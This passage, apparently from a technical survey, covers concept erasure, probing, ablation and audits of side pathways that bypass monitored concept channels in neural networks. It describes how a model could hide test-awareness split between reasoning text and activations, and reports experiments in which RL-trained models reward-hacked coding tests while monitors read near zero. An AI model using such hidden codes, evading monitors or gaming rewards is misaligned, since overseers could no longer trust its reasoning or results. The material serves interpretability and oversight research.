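*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a general version of this for log-linear classifiers, which compute linear scores and turn them into probabilities. If straight boundaries can divide the data into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, then some log-linear classifier with enough labels gives answers that reveal the concept almost perfectly, even from a linearly guarded representation. Earlier researchers had argued that a linear layer on top of an erased representation, such as the one that chooses a language model's next token, could not recover the concept. Their argument fails because picking the highest score is not a linear operation, and a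 language model picks among tens of thousands of tokens.

Classifiers with only two answers are safer, but the proof requires a stronger kind of guardedness, defined using predictors that can express only two levels of confidence. The example above fails that condition, because a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 75% of cases correctly. The paper also shows that, when the classes are equally common and no linear rule's accuracy beats guessing by more than ε, a linear classifier's rate of "yes" answers can differ between the classes by at most 2ε. In the example, ε is 25 percentage points. A classifier that answers "yes" when R exceeds 0.5 does so for half of one class and none of the other, so the gap is 50 points, the maximum the bound allows.

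The paper tested both cases on BERT's representations of biographies, after RLACE had removed gender. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished between two professions leaked very little gender. Two-answer classifiers trained to leak gender leaked somewhat more, because RLACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies. With four to eight answers, classifiers trained to leak recovered almost all the gender information. Those answers were codes chosen by an adversary, not professions, so the result shows that a linear layer can leak gender, not that it usually does. This distinction is less reassuring in a monitored network, because training adjusts the side pathway and the final layer together and favors any code that lowers the loss.

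### Nonlinear erasers

One response is to extend the eraser to nonlinear features with a kernel, a similarity formula that implicitly compares inputs on a larger set of features. A second-degree polynomial kernel, for instance, compares squares and products as well as the original values. An eraser that equalised the class averages of both R and R² would work on the example above.

A reader that compared only the averages of R and R² would fail on a slightly harder case. Let R be −1 or +1 equally often in the first class. In the second class, let R be 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise −2 or +2 equally often. R then averages 0 and R² averages 1 in both classes, even though the absolute value of R always identifies the class: it is 1 in the first and either 0 or 2 in the second. A reader that used fourth powers would detect the difference, because R⁴ averages 1 in the first class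 and 4 in the second.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues found this problem in real word vectors. They played the RLACE game in a kernel's feature space, then trained a small network to convert the result back into ordinary vectors. Before erasure, every kernel classifier identified the gender association of GloVe words more than 99% of the time. Afterwards, a polynomial classifier with the same settings as the eraser was right only 59% of the time on average. But a polynomial classifier with different settings scored 98%, and a network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels in the eraser didn't help.

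*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space stops only linear readers of that space. The paper's method, Obliviator, aims to make the representation fully independent of the concept. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the two are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to reduce their output's dependence on the concept while preserving its dependence on the original representation and on any available task labels.

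Estimating HSIC from a sample requires favouring smooth functions, because a jagged enough function can fit a pattern to any finite sample, even when the variables are unrelated. A low estimate therefore can't rule out a code that changes sharply with small changes in the activations.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses a simpler eraser, an orthogonal projection after which the classes have the same distribution, not just the same mean. The engineer decides how many dimensions to keep. This assumes that the concept occupies a subspace the engineer can delete without losing too much other information. When R is a single number, the only subspace that could hold the concept is the whole representation.

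Akbari and colleagues tested each method with several nonlinear attackers and reported the result of the most accurate one. On three tasks with fine-tuned BERT models, the best earlier method left attackers 12 to 14 points above chance, and Obliviator brought them close to chance. Obliviator also removed useful information, and it removed more when sampling had made race and sentiment correlate. The loss was smaller when Obliviator had task labels. With them, erasing gender from DeepSeek's representations of biographies reduced profession accuracy only mildly. They take this as a sign that the loss depends on how a particular model arranges its information, and not necessarily on a real link between gender and profession.

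Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of other information. Like Moyer and colleagues, they train a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased representation and the concept label, but they use HSIC to penalise dependence on the concept. The table shows approximate profession accuracy on biographies when their method and Obliviator leave about the same amount of gender information. Obliviator's figures are ranges covering more than one version of the method.

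| Language model | Accuracy at recovering gender | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

For comparison, the figure for BERT after LEACE's linear erasure was 77.3%. Nonlinear protection therefore seems to lower the figure by a few more points, although the experiments used different classifiers. The LLaMA result is weaker than it looks because attackers still recovered gender noticeably more often than chance.

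Simai and colleagues also prove that their method achieves perfect nonlinear guardedness if the decoder's reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is exactly independent of the concept. The theorem assumes the independence that an auditor would want to establish, so its informative part is about what survives erasure. They state that it describes the ideal solution, not what a finite training run reaches. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept. That is false for biographies, where profession and gender correlate, though small violations did little harm in their simulations.

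### A concept split between two pathways

Suppose an eraser did make a representation exactly independent of a concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this perfect erasure and proves that the erased representation can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original representation X, where A is the concept. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of biography: female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. Identifying the kind takes 2 bits and gender accounts for one of them, so perfect erasure of gender can keep at most 1 bit.

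A sensible eraser would merge the two kinds of nurse and the two kinds of surgeon. Another eraser could merge female nurses with male surgeons, and male nurses with female surgeons. It too keeps 1 bit, and its output is also independent of gender, so it satisfies the definition equally well. Yet anyone who knows a person's profession can read their gender straight off the output. (Both erasers reach the bound because profession is distributed identically among men and women here. If it weren't, perfect erasure would have to randomise some outputs and would lose more.)

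The odd eraser computes a parity, meaning that its output depends on whether two bits match. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use the same construction to show that independence from an attribute doesn't prevent a representation from revealing it to someone who has other information. In a monitored network, the channel can supply that information. Suppose the channel has neurons for two independent concepts, "sport" and "formal style", each present half the time, and the side pathway R is 1 when exactly one of them is present:

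| Sport | Formal style | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

R is 1 half the time whether or not the text is about sport, and half the time whether or not it is formal. No attacker that reads only R can therefore predict either concept better than chance. But R and the "formal style" neuron together determine "sport" exactly, so a final step that reads both can recover "sport" without using the neuron labelled "sport". If it does, overwriting the "sport" neuron will have no effect, while overwriting "formal style" will make the network behave as if the topic had changed.

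A linear final layer can use parity when choosing among tokens, even though it can't compute parity in a single score. If the network writes 0 as −1, four linear scores, one for each row of the table, are enough to identify the correct row. *Log-linear Guardedness* uses a similar arrangement, with one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane.

Adversarial training might even encourage such a code, because an adversary that reads R and predicts the concepts one at a time penalises a plain copy of "sport" but not the parity. Networks with a hidden layer easily learn the parity of two bits but have much more trouble with the parity of many, so the risk is probably greatest for small groups of concepts. This argument only covers which codes are available, and experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds them.

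An auditor can detect this code by giving an attacker, for each concept, the side pathway and the values of all the other concepts. The auditor then compares this attacker with one that receives only the other concepts' values, because some concepts predict each other ("football" implies "sport"). For Steerling-8B's library, this would take about 33,000 pairs of attackers. Testing every pair of concepts separately would take about 544 million tests and would still miss parities of three concepts.

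A property that appears nowhere in the channel can also be split in this way. Suppose a language model has recognised that someone is testing it. Its written reasoning could contain an apparently random bit, such as a choice between two synonyms, while its activations record whether that bit matches the answer to "is this a test?". The two together give the answer, but either alone reveals nothing about it, as with the key and the coded message of a one-time pad in cryptography. An auditor who studied only the text or only the activations would therefore find nothing.

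### When the task and the concept go together

Ordinary correlation can cause a related problem without any special code. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that when the task and the concept are associated, a representation can't satisfy both global and task-conditional linear guardedness and still carry a linear signal about the task. Global guardedness requires equal class means across the whole dataset, while task-conditional guardedness requires them among examples that share the same task answer.

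The main example is a hospital that shares numerical representations of chest x-rays instead of the images. Recipients may use them to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around the lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, since this reveals earlier treatment. In the data, about 88% of x-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

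Imagine a linear score that averages 1 for x-rays with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, regardless of tubes. It reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already implies. But it averages 0.88 among x-rays with a tube and 0.11 among those without. Global guardedness gives every linear score the same average in both groups, so this score can't survive. More generally, write W for the task label and Z for the concept. If a score averages g₁ when W = 1 and g₀ when W = 0, whatever the value of Z, then the two groups differ by

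β(g₁ − g₀), where β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

Here β is 0.77. Whenever β isn't zero, equal group averages force g₁ to equal g₀, and the score then carries no signal about the diagnosis. An engineer who wants to keep a linear signal has to accept scores whose averages depend on the tube as well. One way to satisfy the global test is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every x-ray with a tube:

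| | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

Both groups now average 0.11, so the global test passes. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 0.77 lower, so the score still reveals the tube when the diagnosis is known. The score is also worse at detecting pneumothorax, because treated cases now score 0.23 and are hard to tell from healthy lungs, which score 0.

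Other global erasers face the same conflict. SPLINCE (Holstege et al.) preserves covariance with the task, so by this proof it must leave some covariance with the concept among patients who share a diagnosis. He et al. also prove a version for full independence. If a representation is independent of the concept but still informative about a task associated with the concept, the representation must depend on the concept once the task label is known. This limit would apply to Obliviator even if it worked perfectly.

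### An eraser that conditions on the task

The alternative that He and colleagues propose is Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It splits the concept into two parts:

- T₀ is Z minus its average among x-rays without a pneumothorax, and is set to 0 for all other x-rays.
- T₁ is Z minus its average among x-rays with a pneumothorax, and is set to 0 for all other x-rays.

Ordinary LEACE then erases both parts at once, which removes at most two directions. Within each diagnosis in the fitting data, every linear score has the same average for x-rays with and without a tube. The original score of 1 or 0 would be allowed, since it doesn't depend on the tube. Fitting TC-LEACE requires both task and concept labels, but the hospital can then apply a single formula to new x-rays without either label.

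He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 x-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest x-rays. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier detects | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
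| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, across all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The LEACE version would have passed two common audits, even though an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. In the first audit, a linear classifier trained and tested on the eraser's own fitting data scored exactly 0.5. In the second, on new patients, the attacker scored 0.804 without the diagnosis. This was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the representation appeared to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

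Most of that 0.771 reflects nonlinear information, which LEACE isn't designed to remove. The leak that the proof predicts is linear and much smaller. To separate this leak from sampling error, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the released data itself. A linear attacker given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

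The clearest benefit of TC-LEACE is therefore accuracy. It cut the linear classifier's loss on pneumothorax from 0.176 to 0.042 and leaked about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE did. It would wrongly appear leakier in an audit across all patients, because it leaves in place the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. TC-LEACE is weakest on rare combinations. Only about 100 x-rays in each fitting set showed a tube without a pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction well in 768 dimensions. In that group, the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

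Post-hoc orthogonalisation, another defence, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, made matters worse. It looks up whether each patient has a tube and subtracts the average difference between patients with and without one. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction marks patients with a tube even among patients with the same diagnosis. Across three networks, it raised a nonlinear attacker's score within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. EleutherAI's label-dependent version of LEACE, described earlier, can add information about the concept in much the same way.

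To see whether the results generalise, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, treating one as the task and the other as the concept to hide, with four different image networks. After LEACE, attackers that knew the task label scored between 0.860 and 0.900 on average, depending on the network, and kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing. As with the x-rays, most of the remaining advantage was nonlinear. On CLIP, one of the four networks, a linear attacker scored 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs, an increase that fits the theory.

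The evidence for TC-LEACE was weaker on faces. The conflict mainly hurts comparisons between people who differ in both task label and concept. On strongly associated pairs, TC-LEACE recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that LEACE lost in these comparisons. It made almost no difference on moderately associated pairs and was slightly worse on weakly associated ones. The improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the results did not support this part of a hypothesis that He and colleagues had fixed in advance. Conditioning on the task seems worthwhile when the association is strong, but the x-rays are so far the only realistic example of this.

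Unlike the hospital's recipients, a monitored network could recover the original pneumothorax score. If its channel correctly showed "chest tube", a linear final layer could add 0.77 back whenever that neuron was on. The conflict would not show up in the network's accuracy, but anyone who knew the diagnosis could still infer the tube's presence from the side pathway. Overwriting the tube neuron would also move the pneumothorax score by 0.77, even though the original score ignored tubes. The erasure can therefore be part of the reason for a strong response to an intervention.

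### What an audit has to state

A report that "attackers could not recover the concept" should specify the attackers, because different kinds can get very different results on the same data. Without the task label, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces after LEACE, while small nonlinear networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. At least one attacker should be as capable as whatever will read the side pathway when the model is in use. If an engineer erases a concept in the middle of a language model, all the remaining layers can read that pathway, and a classifier with one hidden layer is a poor substitute for them.

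The test data must be new to both the eraser and the attacker, because a linear attacker trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE always scores 0.5. He et al. split their data by person, fitted the eraser on one group, trained the attackers on another and tested them on a third. An audit should also report the smallest leak it could have detected, since a test on a small dataset may pass only because it is too noisy to detect a leak. He et al. estimated this threshold by shuffling the labels, and on the x-rays only scores above 0.578 counted as a leak.

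Auditors also have to list everything the attacker has access to. For a side pathway, that should include the final step's other inputs, such as the other concept values or, in a language model, the prompt and the written reasoning. The useful figure is how much the attacker improves when it is also given the side pathway.

Finally, the audit should report results separately for each answer to the task, along with the score that the answer alone would give. For a yes-or-no task, that score is 0.5 + |β|/2. He et al. recommend separate figures because an average can hide the results for a small group, and each of their test sets contained only 34 x-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax. In a monitored language model, the task could be to predict the next word. A complete result might then be that, on new passages with the same next word, adding the side pathway to the other concepts did not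 improve the prediction of "sport" by more than one percentage point for any network with up to three hidden layers.

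## Does recoverable information mean the model uses it?

This kind of audit shows what information someone could recover from a side pathway. Whether the network bypasses the monitored channel depends on how it uses that pathway, and a probe can detect information the network doesn't use or miss information it does.

A probe can find information that the network ignores. Suppose a side pathway carries two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and the final step computes the output as c + r₁. If r₂ records a patient's sex, a probe will always recover it, even though changing r₂ never changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls such information "leftover" from earlier processing.

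A probe can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose a network stores two random digits as one number, so that 3 and 7 become 37. A later layer can recover the 7 by working out the 3 and subtracting 30. But a linear probe on this number explains only about 1% of the variation in the second digit, because the first digit has ten times as much effect on the number.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a list of symbols. The two smallest sizes repeated at least 95% of lists perfectly. Attempts to swap symbols by editing linear parts of the stored representation never worked, but swaps worked 83% to 87% of the time when the researchers assumed that the network stored each position at a different scale.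 The largest networks used separate linear parts, so storing positions at different scales may be most likely when a network has little room to store information.

A nonlinear probe misses less information than a linear one, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a powerful enough probe can succeed by doing the computation itself. One control is to probe an untrained network too. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), nonlinear probes recovered the board from a model trained on Othello moves much better than linear probes did. On a randomised network, they did hardly better than linear probes, so the probe's own power doesn't explain the result.

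Language models can also contain information that doesn't determine their answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one. The information may have raised the correct answer's score, but not enough for the model to choose it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split Gemma-2-9B's activations into 16,384 features and compared those that a truthfulness probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 by both measures. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly by both changed the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for 16 random features. Part of the gap between 13% and 6% is expected,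 because the researchers chose the shared features for their effect on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. A probe's weights seem to be a poor guide to what the model uses, but better than chance.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing use by taking a property away. If a model needs the property for its task, it should do worse without it. They studied BERT, whose task is to predict words, in four steps:

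1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the representation contains the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the property with INLP.
3. Pass the edited representation to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the test after deleting the same number of random directions, as a control.

As a further control, they added the property's true value back as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

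The table shows last-layer results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Word accuracy started at about 94%.

| Property | Most common class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
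| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes for phrase boundaries beat guessing by about 25 points, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. The probe for named entities beat guessing by only 7 points, but removing that information lowered word prediction accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be easy to recover from a layer even when the model doesn't rely on it to predict words.

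That result concerns only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed information about phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, BERT's predictions got somewhat worse. The boundary information recoverable from the last layer may be left over from computation in earlier layers.

### Why a change in behaviour isn't proof of use

The first row of the table is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical dependencies than it first appears. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional representation, so little information of any kind could have survived.

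*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on three of the properties with more precise erasers. The table gives word accuracy, which again started at 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Random, same size as INLP | LEACE | Random, same size as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
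| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In this rerun, random deletion did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those two. LEACE did give such evidence for all three, but the drop from deleting dependency information shrank from 85 points to 7. A third method, which deletes differences between class averages, produced a 15-point drop, although it removed about as much linear information as LEACE. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the deletion method. LEACE's figure could also be too low, because BERT may use nonlinear information that LEACE leaves in place.

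Even a precise eraser removes some information about correlated features. A word's position in a sentence partly predicts its grammatical role, so erasing the role also erases some information about position, and the model may have needed only the position. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can also remove features unnecessarily. Restoring the erased property doesn't fully show whether the model used it, because the extra input and retraining can raise accuracy by more than the erasure lowered it. After LEACE, restoring the property raised word accuracy to about 97%, above the original 94%.

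Another approach is to switch a property instead of removing it. For example, given "the boy with the keys ___ the door", an engineer can edit BERT's activations to represent the subject as plural, then check whether BERT prefers "lock" to "locks". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scored edits from 0 to 1 on completeness, meaning how fully they change the intended property, and selectivity, meaning how little they disturb another one. In the last layer, the removal method INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A switching method built on the same classifiers scored 1.00 and 0.72.

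Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so erasure produces activations that match no real input. This may have made the erasers look worse than they are, since the scoring probes had not been trained on such activations. It is also a problem for amnesic probing, because a model may behave oddly just because its activations are unlike those from real inputs. No method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since reported perfect completeness for a newer switching method on Llama-3-8B.

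### Self-repair

Ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of a network's computation, can also make an important component look unimportant, because later layers can compensate for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a seven-billion-parameter language model complete factual statements, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

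A network can appear to repair itself without any special mechanism for doing so. Suppose one layer adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer always subtracts half of what the first one added, for a net effect of +1. Deleting the first layer's output removes the 2, but the later layer then no longer subtracts 1, so the score falls by only 1. The later layer seems to have made up for half the loss, although it applied the same rule throughout.

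Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then moved the signal in those neurons by steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, E, and fitted a straight line:

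E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Of the 81 components, 68 had a clear slope, and lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two others fairly well. A component that switched on only after damage would have given a flat line and then a jump. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68, so these components were already counteracting the signal before the damage.

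Broader evidence of such opposition comes from undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote.

Estimates of the size of self-repair vary a lot. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial, varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes more than made up for the ablated head's lost effect. They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations. Ahmad and colleagues put that share at no more than 4.5% in the cases they checked.

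Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with scale in six Pythia models completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They disabled attention heads that favour "Mary" and compared the models when this had removed 0.5 logits of those heads' contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up only about a quarter. This is partly because heads in the small model were already strongly suppressing the right answer, so there was more suppression to release.

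This result comes from one narrow task, although the trend also appeared in a second model family. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests the opposite trend, describing the larger GPT-2 models it tested as the extreme cases of compensation. Those models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the two results may not conflict. But an auditor can't correct an ablation result by assuming a standard amount of repair.

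### Removal at one point

Self-repair can restore some of a network's output without recovering the information the network lost. Elazar and colleagues tested recovery directly by using INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, then training new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes' accuracy was 6 to 13 points below normal. When they removed it from any of the remaining layers, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below normal. The later layers may have used nonlinear traces that INLP missed, or recomputed the part of speech from the remaining information about the words. The pattern reversed when the word was masked, and removal from the second layer did lasting damage.

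Removing information at one point in a model shows only that it is missing at that point. If an engineer erases "sport" from a side pathway halfway through a language model, the final step may still have it, so concept scrubbing fits a new eraser at every layer. If the concept is erased just before the final step, no later layer can rebuild it for that token. But when the model processes the next token, its attention layers can still read the previous token's unerased activations from earlier layers.

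### The same near-zero reading, with and without cheating

Probes and ablations examine a finished network, but developers may also want to use a monitor's score as evidence that training has worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) tested whether a low score supports that conclusion.

Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to reason in text and then write short Python programs. Each problem had one test visible to the model, which determined its reward, and further hidden tests. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the visible test's expected answer. They counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. After training without a monitor, 98% of programs cheated by this definition.

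They then trained the model with each of three monitors, penalising it when the monitor's score was high. One monitor was a linear probe on the model's activations. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the common cheat was available from the start. Before this training, all three had separated cheating from honest programs moderately well on the same check (AUROC 0.73 to 0.78). They repeated the training three times for each monitor, changing only the random seed.

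At the end of training, the median score was zero in all six runs with the two timing monitors, although between 9% and 16% of programs cheated in three of those runs and between 88% and 94% cheated in the other three. The average scores didn't reliably track cheating either. For one of the timing monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average.

The activation probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao validated it at the end of the program, but during training they read it after a short exchange added to the end, where its score was almost exactly zero from the first recorded step. About 96% of programs cheated in those runs. Because the probe gave almost no signal there, the runs are weak evidence of how a working probe would have performed.

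Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs or to rank the monitors. The penalty also depended on how a program's score compared with others for the same problem, which made low scores easy to reach. Even so, runs with the same settings and the same median score behaved very differently, and the researchers could tell them apart only by running the hidden tests, which played no part in the reward. The timing score measures when a model settles on an answer, which is only a proxy for whether the answer is a cheat.

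### Comparing the tests

| Test | What the tester does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts a concept from the side pathway | The concept is recoverable | Whether the network uses it, and whether other probes would find more |
| Ablation | Deletes a concept or component and compares the effect with random deletion | The output depends on something in what was deleted | Damage to other features, and compensation by later layers |
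| Intervention on the channel | Overwrites a concept and leaves the side pathway alone | The output responds to the channel | How much the side pathway also contributes |
| Resampling of the side pathway | Keeps the channel's content and swaps in a side pathway from another input with the same content | How much the side pathway changes the output for someone who has read the channel | Which information in the side pathway is responsible |

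A network that computes c + r responds perfectly to interventions on c, however large r is. CB-LLM's steering scores have this limitation. Resampling bears most directly on the monitor's condition, I(Y;R|C) = 0, and with enough matching inputs it measures the quantity itself:

1. Run the network on an input and record c, r and the output probabilities, p(y|c,r).
2. Collect the side pathways of other inputs that have the same c.
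3. Run the final step on c with each of these side pathways, and average the output probabilities. The result, p(y|c), is the best prediction for someone who knows only c.
4. Measure how far the original probabilities are from this average, and repeat for many inputs.

The mean of those distances is exactly the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;R|C) = average of Σ p(y|c,r) log₂ [p(y|c,r) / p(y|c)]

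where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. In the earlier AND example, swapping B can change the output only when A = 1, and the test gives the same 0.5 bit as the direct calculation.

Because the replacement comes from an input with the same c, the test can miss some copies. Suppose the final step outputs a copy of A from the side pathway. Every input with the same A has the same copy, so resampling changes nothing. This result is correct for the monitor's condition, but the test can't detect that overwriting A would have no effect. Using the side pathway from a random input would change the output half the time and expose the copy. The random replacements that Zabounidis and colleagues used and the fixed ones in Debot and Marra's score can both detect such copies, so an auditor also needs a test of that kind.

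The hardest part is finding inputs that match. A large dataset may contain many matches when the channel has 22 yes-or-no concepts, but may contain none when it has 33,000 concepts or a page of written reasoning. If an input's only match is itself, the swap changes nothing and the test result is zero, however heavily the network relies on the side pathway. Looser matching can overstate that reliance, because some of the change in the output may come from differences visible in the channel.

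The auditor also has to decide what counts as the channel's content. If people read a concept score of 0.83 as "black wings", the test should hold "black wings" fixed and let the decimals vary along with the side pathway. Holding the exact score fixed would treat any information hidden in the decimals as if people could read it.

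## Does the monitored channel stay informative under training pressure?

Testing a finished network can't show whether its monitored channel will stay informative if training continues. A chain of thought is especially vulnerable to training pressure because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so any reward for the answer can change the reasoning too. Developers may reward a model for succeeding at the task, for passing a monitor's check of its reasoning, or for reasoning that is informative about the output, and these rewards have very different effects.

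### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Anwar and colleagues compare the three using I(O;Z|X), where X is the prompt, Z is the written reasoning and O is the output. This measures how much someone who already knows the prompt, and how the model tends to respond to it, would learn about the output from reading the reasoning.

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a coding prompt with any of four programs. Two are honest and two cheat, and each pair has one with short variable names and one with long names. Identifying the program takes 2 bits.

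| What the reasoning reveals | Information about the program | Information about cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether the names are short or long | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether the program cheats | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The two kinds of reasoning that score 1 bit are equally informative about the program, but only one would help a monitor. If Y is the property being monitored, here cheating, then

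I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

Only the first term on the right concerns cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y;Z|X)), compared with reading the prompt alone. If I(Y;Z|X) is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. They still reward the whole sum, because they can do so without labels and without deciding in advance which misbehaviour to look for.

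During training, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The estimate for one response compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 pieces of reasoning. With four responses instead of 16, the output's probability might be 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1 bit. If the output were equally likely after all four, the estimate would be 0. The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length and cap the reward.

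### Task reward

They trained Qwen models with seven billion parameters in three environments, each with a loophole:

- In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs. Two visible tests determine the reward, and a hidden third test catches programs that work only on the visible ones.
- In BigMath, the model answers hard mathematics questions, and the checker accepts either the correct answer or any negative number.
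- In Lean4, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Any translation that compiles earns the reward, even if it replaces the statement with something trivial.

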